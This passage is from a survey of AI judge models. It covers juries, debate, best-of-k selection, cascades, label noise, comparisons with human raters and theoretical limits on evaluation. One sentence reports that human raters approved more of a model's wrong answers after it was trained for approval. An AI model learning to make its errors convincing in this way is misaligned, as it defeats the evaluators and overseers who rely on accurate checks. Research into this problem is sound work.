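Yang and colleagues also tried combining judges from different developers. These mixed juries, too, performed worse than they would have if the jurors' errors had been independent, perhaps partly because all the jurors used the same prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median verdict of a classifier and judges from three companies, but this never did significantly better than the most accurate member alone. They also cite a more favourable 2024 result from Verga and colleagues, who found that juries of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias. A jury can more easily reduce a preference that only one company's models have than correct an error that all its members make.

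Larger judges may make the problem worse. Rao and Callison-Burch cite two 2025 studies of models in general. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different providers. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If the same is true of judging, combining judges will help less as they improve.

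Wrong labels could explain part of any such trend, however. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a set of two-way choices are wrong, and that two judges' real errors are independent. When both judges are right about a mislabelled item, both are counted as wrong. The measured correlation between their errors is about 0.10 if each judge really errs on 20% of items, but about 0.69 if each errs on 2%, because most of the measured errors are then correct verdicts on mislabelled items. Better judges' errors would therefore appear more correlated even if their real errors were independent.

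Judges can also exchange arguments before they vote. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds on LLMBar and found large changes when they paired a weak judge with a strong one. Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 together scored 89.7% in the final decision, 24 points higher than in the first round. GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so the debate did no better than the stronger judge by itself. Pairs of similar strength gained between 0.5 and 5 points. Even these gains are uncertain, because the software recorded an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and did not count how often this happened. Some of the apparent improvement may have occurred only because the software could read a later reply.

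### Using more verdicts to choose an answer

Judges often select the best of several candidate answers. Generating more candidates increases the number of verdicts, and it can also increase the damage done by a poor judge. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study this with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each answer is a number, and a generator trained on noisy examples produces k candidates. The judge has its own idea of the right number and selects candidate yᵢ with a probability proportional to:

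exp(−(yᵢ − judge's preferred answer)² / T)

The temperature T sets how strictly the judge selects. At T = 0, it always selects the candidate closest to its preferred answer. The error is the average squared distance between the selected answer and the true one.

The main result is that the benefit of more candidates depends on how close the judge's preferred answers are to the truth. The error keeps falling as the number of candidates, k, grows if the judge is good, but with a poor judge it falls at first and then rises, so there is a best value of k.

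Suppose, for example, that the true answer is 10, the generator's candidates centre on 8 with a standard deviation of 2, and the judge gives the highest scores to answers closest to 13. With four candidates, the one closest to 13 will typically be around 10, so the judge's error happens to offset the generator's. With thousands of candidates, one will be almost exactly 13, and the judge will choose it.

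At high temperatures, where the judge has only a weak influence, the error is approximately:

Δ_T² + s² − (1 − 1/k) × (2s²/T) × (2Δ_TΔ_R + s²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates, Δ_T is the generator's average answer minus the true answer, and Δ_R is the generator's average answer minus the judge's preferred answer. More candidates reduce the error if 2Δ_TΔ_R + s² is positive, which it always is when the judge's preferred answer and the true answer lie on the same side of the generator's average. The formula also explains Halder and Pehlevan's surprising finding that the judge with the lowest error is generally not the one whose preferred answer is exactly right. When the judge's influence is weak, the selected answer moves only part of the way towards the judge's preference, so a judge whose preference overshoots the truth can bring the selected answer closer to the truth.

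With a perfect judge at T = 0 and a large number of candidates k, the error is proportional to 1/k², so doubling k cuts the error to a quarter. This is because the closest candidate is about 1/k from the truth, and the error is the square of that distance. The advantage of adding candidates over collecting more training data shrinks as the task gets harder.

Halder and Pehlevan checked these predictions on school mathematics problems, using answers from Llama 3 8B and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and scores from two 7-billion-parameter judges. They again found a best number of candidates and a best temperature. Because the models are small and their answers are not points on a line, the experiment supports the general pattern but not any particular value of k. A more accurate judge should let a developer use more candidates before the errors grow. In this setting, extra sampling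 complements a better judge but cannot replace one.

### Cascades

A cascade spends more computation only where it seems necessary. A cheap judge answers every item and reports how confident it is. It passes items below some confidence threshold to a costlier judge, the fallback. For this to beat the fallback alone, the cheap judge must sometimes be right where the fallback is wrong:

gain over the fallback = share of items kept where only the cheap judge is right − share kept where only the fallback would be right

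Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on 5,003 items, each consisting of a text and one rubric criterion. The items came from seven public benchmarks and were divided into nine panels. Two panels had yes-or-no questions about chemistry answers and health advice. The other seven used graded scales for learner essays, dialogues and answers to everyday questions. Human ratings were the standard in all nine panels.

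The cheap judges were two decision models, which are classifiers that generate no text. Subramanian also compared models of this kind with ordinary judges. The main one was Jev, from the company TypeSafe, and the second was Perplexity's Decider. They were backed up by three fast judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

When Jev, a classifier that answers at once, was confidently wrong, the three judges that reason usually gave the same wrong answer. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven graded panels, 84 items in all, and found that the judges repeated Jev's error in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). They estimated that independent errors would have produced 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human label. For the Decider, the observed and expected rates were 86.5% and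 47.9%.

The cascades therefore gained little. With fast judges as the fallback, the best cascade starting with Jev scored 2.7 points above the best single judge, but only when the researchers chose the threshold on the same items used for scoring. When they chose the threshold on half the texts and tested it on the other half, the gain in the default runs was at most 1.5 points, and on six of nine panels the cascade did worse than the best single judge. The Decider's cascades also gained little, but mostly because the Decider was itself the best single judge on six panels, so it had no better judge to pass its doubtful items to.

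Cascades save money. On seven of the nine panels, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best of the three fast judges at less than half that judge's cost. This is possible partly because the judges make some of the same errors. When the cheap judge confidently keeps an item it gets wrong, the cascade loses no accuracy if the fallback would also have been wrong.

More expensive fallbacks did not remove the shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gave Jev's wrong answer in 94.8% of verdicts. No cascade beat the best single judge from either price tier by more than 1.7 points. These results are limited evidence about size, because the Google and DeepSeek models in the higher tier are older than the fast ones they replaced, and the researchers did not test a flagship such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

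### Shared errors or doubtful labels

An "error" in these experiments is a disagreement with human raters, and the raters may be wrong. On all seven graded panels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On the panel of assistant replies, a version of κ for graded scales averaged 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that noisy labels or an offset shared by the judges could produce this pattern. If every judge scores exactly one level below the raters, the judges will agree perfectly with one another but never with the labels.

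The essay panel shows a clear offset of this kind. Raters placed 36.3% of items in the top two of five levels, while neither Jev nor any of the fast judges placed more than 4.2% there. The researchers suspect that the raters followed conventions that the judges' rubric did not mention. Rounding also contributes, since nearly half of the essay labels are averages that fell exactly between two levels and were rounded up. With this rounding, the Decider marks essays 0.46 levels too low on average, but if those labels are rounded down instead, its average is almost exactly right.

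The 50.3% baseline was meant to allow for a common offset. Across all of Jev's errors, the judges repeated its answer more often than their baseline on every graded panel. The excess was only 8.6 points on the essays, where the offset explains most of the repeats. It ranged from 18.8 to 34.2 points on the other six panels, so an offset probably doesn't explain all the repeats there.

Label noise is harder to rule out. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on panels with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. On those items, the judges may have chosen the more defensible answer. The other ten errors contradict a unanimous verdict, but they are too few to estimate how often judges share a real mistake.

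Two of the panels are also poor standards of quality. On the assistant replies, a rule that always gave the same score matched the labels 60.0% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the fast judges. On the answers to everyday questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the text scored 68.1%, about as well as the judges that read it.

Rao and Callison-Burch propose giving the judges' rubric to untrained human readers. If those readers also marked the essays too low, the rubric would be the likely cause. If they matched the original raters, the judges would share a fault that a vote among them would not correct.

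## Judges and human raters compared against an independent standard

When human labels are the standard, a judge is marked wrong each time it correctly disagrees with a rater. Its score can show that it matches the raters, or that it predicts their labels better than another person would, but not that it is more accurate than they are.

A fair comparison of judge models and human raters must score both on the same items, against a standard that neither supplies, such as the verdict of the person who asked the question or an error deliberately planted in the answer. Few studies do this. Most compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another, and small choices in the calculation can determine whether the judge or the experts appear more reliable.

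### Search results rated by the searcher

Search companies test their rankings with relevance labels, which record how useful a page is for a given query. The best labels come from the person who typed the query, but companies can collect only a limited number of these, so they usually pay other people to guess what the searcher wanted. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) compared these paid labellers with GPT-4 at Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

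Their standard was the searcher's own rating. Employees, contractors and members of the public tagged results from their own searches as good, neutral or bad, at or near the time of the search. These tags produced about 2.5 million pairs, in about ten languages, in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. A labeller was right about a pair if it scored the preferred result higher.

| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers |
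|---|---|
| Best crowd workers, closely supervised | +19% |
| Microsoft employees, mostly specialists in search metrics | +24% |
| GPT-4 | +28% |

This comparison used an independent standard, so the judge could score higher than the paid labellers, and it did. Thomas and colleagues argue that paid labels are weak because labellers can systematically misunderstand what searchers want. For example, someone who types the name of a site often just wants to go there, and a labeller who doesn't realise this gives the site no credit.

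GPT-4's lead over the employees is small (1.28 against 1.24, or about 3%), and the comparison has no margins of error. Its lead over typical crowd workers is much larger. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so if it means the share of pairs put in the right order, the crowd workers were right on at most 78% of pairs.

GPT-4 also had an advantage over the human labellers. The researchers chose its prompt by testing candidates against searchers' own labels, while the human labellers worked from guidelines. In a second experiment, GPT-4's agreement with the standard depended heavily on the prompt. This experiment used TREC-Robust, a public collection whose assessors described what they were looking for and then labelled documents themselves, so the standard again came from the person who set the task. GPT-4's κ with the assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 prompts, and from 0.50 to 0.72 when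 the best prompt was reworded without changing its design.

Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which people re-judged 120 documents from the same collection. Crowd workers reached a κ of 0.24 to 0.52 with the original assessors, and workers in a supervised laboratory reached 0.58. The model did better than the laboratory workers with six of the 32 prompts and worse than the weakest crowd workers with three. The comparison is rough because the samples differed, but it suggests that the same model can do better or worse than people depending on its prompt.

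Choosing the best of many prompts could also exaggerate a judge's accuracy. The researchers checked for this on TREC-Robust by splitting the labels into two halves 1,000 times. Every time, the prompt that did best on one half also beat the plainest prompt on the other. They still consider web search an easy case in some ways, because the model had learned from the same kind of text it was labelling. The test queries also came with descriptions of what the searcher wanted, and the researchers expect less accurate labels for ordinary queries, which lack these descriptions.

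### Planted bugs and graded proofs

Programming offers another independent standard, because a researcher can plant a bug in code and see who finds it. OpenAI tested CriticGPT this way in 2024. CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques of code produced by ChatGPT, caught more of the planted bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with the model made fewer of these false reports than the model alone. Planted bugs may be easier or harder to find than the ones models produce by themselves, so the result does not give a detection rate for ordinary code.

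A mathematical proof is either valid or not, but in practice people usually decide which. The Open Proof Corpus (2025) contains more than 5,000 proofs written by language models and graded by people. IMO-Bench (Google DeepMind, 2025) includes 1,000 human gradings of proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both projects found that judges can come close to the human grades, but because those grades were the standard, neither dataset can show that a judge grades better than people do.

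The Open Proof Corpus trained a model with 8 billion parameters on its human grades, and the model assessed proofs about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model tested. As with preference data, a small judge improved a lot when it was trained on other items graded by the people who set the standard.

### Translation, with people in the ranking

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) regularly ranks automatic metrics by how closely their scores agree with human ratings. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) adds human raters to this ranking. The researchers used one group's ratings as the standard and ranked the other groups alongside the metrics by how closely they matched it. They kept only texts for which the groups shared no members, because a person in two groups would have inflated the agreement between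 them.

The group that set the standard followed MQM, a detailed protocol for experienced annotators. Some competing groups also used MQM, and others used simpler protocols. Each competitor had to rank translation systems, and then rank different translations of the same text. Most of the leading metrics resemble scalar reward models, but GEMBA is a judge model. The table shows the percentage accuracy of GEMBA and the human groups on both tasks.

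| Test set | GEMBA, ordering systems | Human groups | GEMBA, ordering translations | Human groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2023 | 94.5 | 88.9–93.5 | 58.5 | 46.7–58.4 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 93.2 | 86.3–95.5 | 52.8 | 39.4–52.9 |
| English–Spanish, 2024 | 85.7 | 80.1 | 67.7 | 63.8 |

GEMBA was level with the best human groups in 2023 and ahead of the only competing group in 2024. In the 2020 data, however, the groups that used MQM consistently ranked at the top. The judge could in one sense outrank the competing groups, because all of them were measured against the same outside standard. But that standard was still a set of human ratings, so a higher rank may only mean a closer match to one protocol or to particular raters' habits. Proietti and colleagues mention a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement because its developers had optimised it to imitate the raters.

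They also doubt that the test is hard enough. A metric that measures only fluency tied with a human group at ranking systems and placed above it at ranking individual translations. Such a metric can't detect a fluent sentence that has the wrong meaning, so if it still does as well as people, the translations in the test probably differ mainly in small points of style.

The method of ordering translations also seems to favour metrics, because earlier work found that it rewards scores that vary continuously, and human raters give whole marks from a short scale. In the 2023 English–German set, only 145 texts had ratings from every group. Most of the human groups also ordered systems no better than old metrics that count matching words, which could mean that the ratings were poor. Proietti and colleagues therefore consider it too early to claim that metrics have reached human level, although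 their result held when they used other groups' ratings as the standard.

### Health answers marked against a rubric

In HealthBench, an OpenAI test of health advice, the judge reads a conversation and a model's reply, then decides whether the reply meets one criterion written by a physician. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of these conversations to Japan and compared nine judge configurations with physicians. For each case, two physicians independently marked one reply. A group centred on the project's physician co-authors then settled their disagreements, producing 997 final verdicts.

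The researchers used balanced F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on the "met" and "not met" verdicts so that the commoner one does not dominate. (For each verdict, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the true cases it finds.)

| Comparison | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| Nine judges against the final verdicts | 0.795–0.851 |
| The two physicians against each other | 0.756 |
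| Each physician against the final verdicts | 0.858 and 0.898 |

Both physicians scored higher against the settled verdict than any of the nine judges. All nine judges' scores against that verdict were above the 0.756 between physicians, but this doesn't show that the judges did better. The 0.756 compares one physician with another, and a single physician's ratings contain more individual errors than the settled verdict does.

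The physicians' scores are no fairer, because their own votes formed the standard. They disagreed on 24.4% of the criteria they both marked. Where they agreed, their verdict presumably stood. Where they disagreed, exactly one of them matched the final verdict, because the criteria are yes-or-no questions. So their average agreement with the standard must be about 100 − 24.4/2 = 87.8%, however good their judgment is, and their two reported scores do average 0.878.

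A fairer estimate uses only the rate at which the physicians agreed. If two equally accurate physicians make independent errors and agree on 75.6% of criteria, each is right on about 86% of them. On those assumptions, the best judge, at 0.851, was probably about as accurate as one physician. On cases that also appear in HealthBench's own comparison with physicians, Hisada and colleagues found that judges scored slightly lower than physicians, at 0.667 to 0.674 against 0.728.

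Larger judges had no advantage here. Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off scored highest at 0.851, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.850, and GPT-6.1-Sol scored lowest at 0.795. Switching reasoning on lowered Qwen's score to between 0.820 and 0.825. The margin of error for Qwen's best score runs from 0.826 to 0.874, so these scores don't reliably rank the leading judges. A rubric that already spells out what to look for may leave little for a stronger model to work out.

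*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test of the same kind, has a much larger sample of physicians. Two separate groups, totaling 135 physicians, each made 82,500 matching decisions. One group was mostly residents, who are still in specialist training, and the other was nearly all attending physicians. The researchers call the agreement between the groups a "realistic reference point" for a judge. This agreement is a good guide to how much physicians differ, but the standard still comes from physicians.

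The choice of judge can matter more than these close scores suggest. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to compare pairs of answers that one model had written and another had inserted errors into. GPT-4.1 is the recommended judge for HealthBench, and the researchers repeated the grading with three strong judges from different families. Each pair could come out as a win, a tie or a loss. The three judges were unanimous on about 38% of pairs, while only two agreed on 53.6% and all three differed on 8.8%. Because the inserted errors provide a standard independent of both judges and raters, the same design could be used to compare judges fairly with physicians.

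### When the rubric or the judge lacks local knowledge

A judge that follows a rubric faithfully can still misjudge an answer if the rubric is wrong. Hisada and colleagues show this with a conversation about acute chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese. A reply by Claude Opus 5.5 told the Japanese user to call 119 for an ambulance. It scored 0.51 under a translated rubric that still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the version adapted to Japan. Of 54 replies from 18 models, none met the Brazilian criterion for the emergency call and 48 met the Japanese one.

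Some of HealthBench's original criteria were also faulty. One took away points for correct first aid, and one case both rewarded and penalised advice to stop taking a medicine. A judge and a physician who both apply such a criterion literally will agree but grade the reply wrongly.

A 2026 study from Rwanda in *npj Digital Medicine* tested AI judges on a task where local knowledge matters. Six physicians and five language models assessed 524 question-and-answer pairs on 11 criteria. The best model matched the physicians on 4 of the 11. The models also missed concerns about demographic bias that the local clinicians raised.

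The physicians were the standard, so the judges could not have outperformed them. On demographic bias, however, a local clinician's view is a reasonable standard because it rests on knowing the patients. The Bing comparison also took its standard from the person with first-hand knowledge, but the advantage was reversed because the paid raters were the outsiders.

### Professional work

In *GDPval*, an OpenAI test of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts in 44 occupations to compare finished work such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. The experts were not told who had produced each piece, although a model's style may have given it away. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers also trained an automated grader to make these comparisons as an expert would. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another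 71% of the time.

The five-point difference in agreement understates the gap in accuracy. If there are two possible outcomes and errors are independent, experts who agree on 71% of comparisons are each right about 82% of the time, and a grader that agrees with them on 66% is right about 75% of the time. A grader more accurate than a single expert would have agreed with the experts on more than 71% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues do not regard the grader as a full substitute for experts, and they withhold its results on some tasks because of its limitations.

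Raters agree far more often when the criteria are specific. *MKA* (2026), which also tests models on professional tasks, breaks each task into pass-or-fail criteria. Its judge agreed with human raters on 96.2% of verdicts, and the raters agreed with one another on 99.8%. The researchers describe this as 96.4% of the human ceiling. The gap looks larger when measured by disagreement, because the judge differed from raters on 3.8% of verdicts, about 19 times the 0.2% rate among the raters themselves.

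When raters are this close to unanimous, their verdicts are nearly as good as an independent standard, unless they all share a mistake. Most of the judge's disagreements with them are then probably the judge's errors. An error rate near 4% may be acceptable for comparing models, because errors partly cancel out, but a reply marked on 25 criteria would get one wrong mark on average.

Researchers can also ask experts whether they accept a judge's grade, which is an easier test to pass. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders wrote their own rubrics and assigned their own scores before seeing the automated ones. They rated 96% of the automated grading as acceptable or mainly acceptable. But the judge's score was within ten percentage points of the human score only 40% of the time, while two human graders were that close 46.7% of the time.

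The sample was apparently small. In a related check of the rubrics, 96% of comparisons passed and one was rated invalid, which implies about 25 comparisons. If the score comparison was about as small, the gap between 40% and 46.7% could easily be chance. The more reliable finding is that graders accepted many scores that were far from their own. A person who sees a grade with reasons attached may accept it as one defensible view, so an acceptance rate is weak evidence of accuracy.

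### One rater against an average of several

Rao and Callison-Burch compare judges with individual raters on six panels of graded items. They score each rater against the rounded average of the other raters and call the result the rater reference. The table gives the percentage of items on which judges and raters chose exactly the right level. The last two columns cover the three fast judge models and the two decision models.

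| Panel | One rater | Best judge model | Best decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 51.4 | 29.8 | 51.0 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED) | 63.8 | 60.6 | 66.7 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 64.9 | 56.9 | 51.6 |
| Answers to everyday questions (LFQA) | 55.4 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
| Replies about a given topic (USR-TopicalChat) | 61.7 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Replies in a given persona (USR-PersonaChat) | 72.6 | 60.6 | 57.8 |

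The judges score 16 points higher than the human raters on everyday questions and 12 points lower on persona replies. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the raters' score is not an upper limit on a judge's score, because the two are measured against different averages. A judge is compared with the average of all the raters, while each rater is compared with the average of the other raters, which includes one fewer opinion.

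Suppose three raters give an item 2, 2 and 3. The average is 2.33, which rounds to 2, so a judge that answers 2 is right. Each rater, however, is compared with the average of the other two. For both raters who answered 2, that average is 2.5, which rounds up to 3, so they count as wrong. For the rater who answered 3, it is 2, so that rater is wrong too. All three raters score zero on an item that the judge gets right, even though two of them gave the same answer as the judge.

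The lead on everyday questions has another weakness, because no judge did significantly better than the 68.1% scored by the rule that looks only at whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer. This rule can work if most answers from the same source receive the same average mark. Averaging removes much of the variation between raters and leaves the typical difference between ChatGPT's answers and Reddit users'. A judge could get most of its score by recognising each source's style, even if it couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

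Individual raters scored 55.4%, worse than this rule, even though they had read the answers and the rule ignores the text. This suggests that their personal standards varied, and that exact agreement with an average penalises this variation heavily.

The result also depends on the measure. On whole dialogues, people lead in exact accuracy but fall behind on the version of κ for graded scales, which averages 0.29 for one rater and 0.35 for a set of four judges (the three judge models and the decision model Jev). On persona replies, the raters' lead almost disappears, with 0.52 for the raters and 0.50 for the judges. People keep a large lead only on the essays, at 0.50 to 0.18, because most of the judges gave much lower marks than the raters did. The decision model that reached 51.0% on the essays shows that software can get about as close to the average mark as one rater does, but three general-purpose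 judges following a written rubric did not get that close.

### Tasks on which judges win, draw and lose

Model judges have beaten paid workers at predicting which web page a searcher preferred and at finding planted bugs in code. In both cases the model read a familiar kind of text, while the workers had to guess what someone else wanted or find a fault by close reading. The web page result, from Bing, also depended on using searchers' own labels to choose the model's prompt, and the model's advantage was 28% over typical crowd workers but about 3% over specialist staff.

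On other tasks, judges and human raters perform about equally well. Judges rank translation systems about as well as a second group of trained raters, and they apply a detailed medical rubric about as accurately as one physician, or slightly less so. Both results compare judges with a single rater or group, using the judgments of other people in the same line of work as the standard. They don't show whether a judge would match several raters combined, or detect anything that the raters all miss.

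AI judges have done worse than human raters on whole pieces of professional work, on most of the criteria in Rwanda and on learner essays. They also made more errors than people on pass-or-fail criteria so clear that raters almost never disagreed. People set the standard in all of these comparisons, so some correct judgments by the AI may have been counted as errors. That is a plausible explanation for the judges' worse results where experts often disagree, as in GDPval, but a weak one where experts are nearly unanimous.

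## Theory: judging a model as capable as the judge

Developers most need verdicts on their newest models, which may be at least as capable as any available judge. The judge can then miss the model's errors and mark down correct answers it could not have produced itself. One remedy is to compare some of the judge's verdicts with true labels, such as verified answers or careful expert verdicts, and correct for the difference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, this method can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

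The main counterargument is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a judge can be more accurate than a model of equal ability. This is true of only some tasks.

### How an accurate judge can scramble a ranking

In Dorner and colleagues' setting, every answer has a true score of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), which is expensive to obtain. A judge also scores each answer 1 or 0, at a lower cost. The aim is to estimate the share of a model's answers that are right.

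Suppose a judge marks models on 100 questions with two possible answers each, using its own answers as the key, and 80 of those are correct. Models A and B both get those 80 questions right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15 right. The judge marks A wrong on those 5 and right on the 15 that A and the judge both get wrong, so A scores 95. B scores 85 by the same reasoning. The true scores are 85 for A and 95 for B, so the judge has reversed the ranking.

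Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on questions with two possible answers when every model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fully meet this condition, but the effect still appears. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B to grade ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the resulting ranking was badly out of order, even though the judge was right on 79% of the questions.

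A judge can agree with the true scores on most answers and still rank models wrongly. If it agrees on a share a of a model's answers, its average verdict on that model can be too high or too low by up to 1 − a. In the worst case, it can reliably rank only models whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − a). At 85% agreement, that is a gap of 30 points, and ranking two models that are two points apart would require more than 99% agreement. The ranking would still be correct if the judge had the same bias towards every model, but a developer cannot know in advance whether that bias will be the same for a new model.

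### Correcting a judge with a few true labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge verdicts with a few true labels. With invented figures, it works like this:

1. The judge marks 10,000 of a model's answers and approves 74%.
2. Experts and the judge both mark another 200 answers, chosen at random. The experts approve 79% and the judge approves 72.5%.
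3. The difference of 6.5 points estimates the judge's bias. Adding it to 74% gives an estimate of 80.5%.

The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. With a poor judge, however, it can vary more from sample to sample than the experts' average alone. A weight λ solves this problem by controlling how much the judge counts:

estimate = expert average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small set)

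At λ = 1, the formula is the three-step calculation above, and at λ = 0 it leaves out the judge's verdicts. Those verdicts indicate whether the experts' sample happened to be unusually easy or hard. Here the judge approved slightly fewer answers in the sample than in the large set, so the experts' 79% is probably a little low.

The best λ is higher when the judge's scores follow the true scores more closely. If a model answers correctly 80% of the time and the judge correctly grades about 90% of both good and bad answers, the best λ is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 80.0%. The standard error falls from 2.8 percentage points with the experts alone to about 2.0.

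With unlimited judge verdicts and the best λ, the method is worth as much as multiplying the number of true labels by:

saving factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores, and r² is the share of the variation in true scores that the judge can predict. More judge verdicts don't help with the rest. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same kind of data.

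### How many labels a judge can save

In the table, the model is again right 80% of the time, and each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. The last column uses the full variance formula for a developer who has only ten judge verdicts for each true label.

| Judge accuracy | Correlation r | Saving factor, unlimited judge verdicts | Saving factor, ten verdicts per true label |
|---|---|---|---|
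| 80% | 0.51 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 16.5 | 6.9 |

For the 90% judge, the calculation starts with the share of answers it approves, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Dorner and colleagues' formula for a two-way score then gives:

r² = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.9 − 0.74)² / (0.74 × 0.26) = 0.53

The saving factor for the 90% judge is therefore 1 / (1 − 0.53), or about 2.1. A developer who would otherwise need 1,000 true labels needs about 735 with the 80% judge, 470 with the 90% judge and 60 with the 99% judge.

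These figures assume that the judge's errors are symmetric. A judge that approves every answer is also right 80% of the time on this model, but it saves nothing. A model that judges its own answers and accepts them all is such a judge, and judges that share many of the model's errors come close to being one. A judge that catches every wrong answer but rejects a quarter of the right ones is also 80% accurate, with a saving factor of 1.6.

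The theorem covers all these patterns. If the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right, r² cannot exceed one half and the saving factor cannot exceed 2. The limit on the saving factor rises to 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many.

The labels also have to be accurate. If experts mislabelled 5% of answers at random, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only 0.86 with their labels, which gives a saving factor of 3.7. Large savings therefore require labels much more accurate than most human ones. The corrected estimate would also converge to 77%, the share of answers the experts approve, instead of the true 80%.

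Savings on real test sets were smaller still. On MMLU, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading judges assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below 2. It never reached 2 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged six models against expert preferences. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, but the limit depends on relative accuracy, so it still applies to a newer judge unless that judge is more accurate than the model it assesses.

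The theorem also applies to human raters. If crowd workers are less accurate than the model, their labels can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. Dorner and colleagues' result therefore supports using accurate labels, whether they come from people or models.

One way around the limit is to use outside knowledge of the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of true and false approval into the estimate. In a simple version of the idea:

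true score = (share approved − false approval rate) / (true approval rate − false approval rate)

Suppose a judge approves 74% of a new model's answers, and on older models' answers it approved 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. If those rates still hold, the new model's true score is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 80%, and no expert has to label its answers. But the new model's mistakes may be more convincing. If the judge approves 30% of them and the true score is still 80%, the judge will approve 78% of all answers and the formula will give 85%. Wen and colleagues found that human raters approved more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained for approval.

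### Whether checking is easier than answering

Dorner and colleagues assume that judging a task is about as hard as doing it, but for many problems judging is easier, at least in principle. Solving a large sudoku can take an enormous search, while checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage by having a model mark a batch of answers and discarding the ones it rates poorly:

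generation–verification gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

The relative gap is the accuracy gained by filtering divided by the error rate before filtering. If filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, the gap is 10 percentage points and the relative gap is 10/40, or 25%.

A judge can produce a large gap and still save few true labels. The 80% judge in the earlier example approves 68% of the answers, and 64 of those 68 points are right answers. Keeping only approved answers raises accuracy from 80% to 94%, but the judge has a saving factor of only 1.4. It is much more useful for selecting answers than for measuring how good the model is. People on the two sides of the argument are therefore partly talking about different uses of a judge.

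Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on two sets of mathematics problems. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and marked each answer once. With nearly every marking method, the smallest models gained nothing. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in their initial training. The absolute gap showed no such trend. In one comparison without written reasoning, it fell from 5.3 points for Qwen2 1.5B to 2.4 for Qwen2 72B. A strong model has fewer errors to remove, and they are harder to spot.

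The researchers also had models mark each other's answers. Larger judges produced larger gaps for the same answering model, but each judge's gap shrank as the answering model grew. A fixed judge therefore becomes less useful as the models it assesses improve. Small judges sometimes did not help at all with a larger model's answers.

The advantage of checking also varied greatly between tasks. The table gives results for three Qwen2 models on factual trivia and four-by-four sudoku puzzles.

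| Model | Trivia, accuracy | Trivia, gap (points) | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Size made no difference on trivia, where a model that doesn't know the answer has nothing to check it against. On sudoku, filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, but the smaller models could not use the simple check. Song and colleagues suggest that even this check takes some reasoning ability, and that training data contains far more checking of mathematics than of sudokus. When an answer can be checked by reasoning, a larger judge may therefore have an ability that smaller ones lack altogether.

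### Recognising facts

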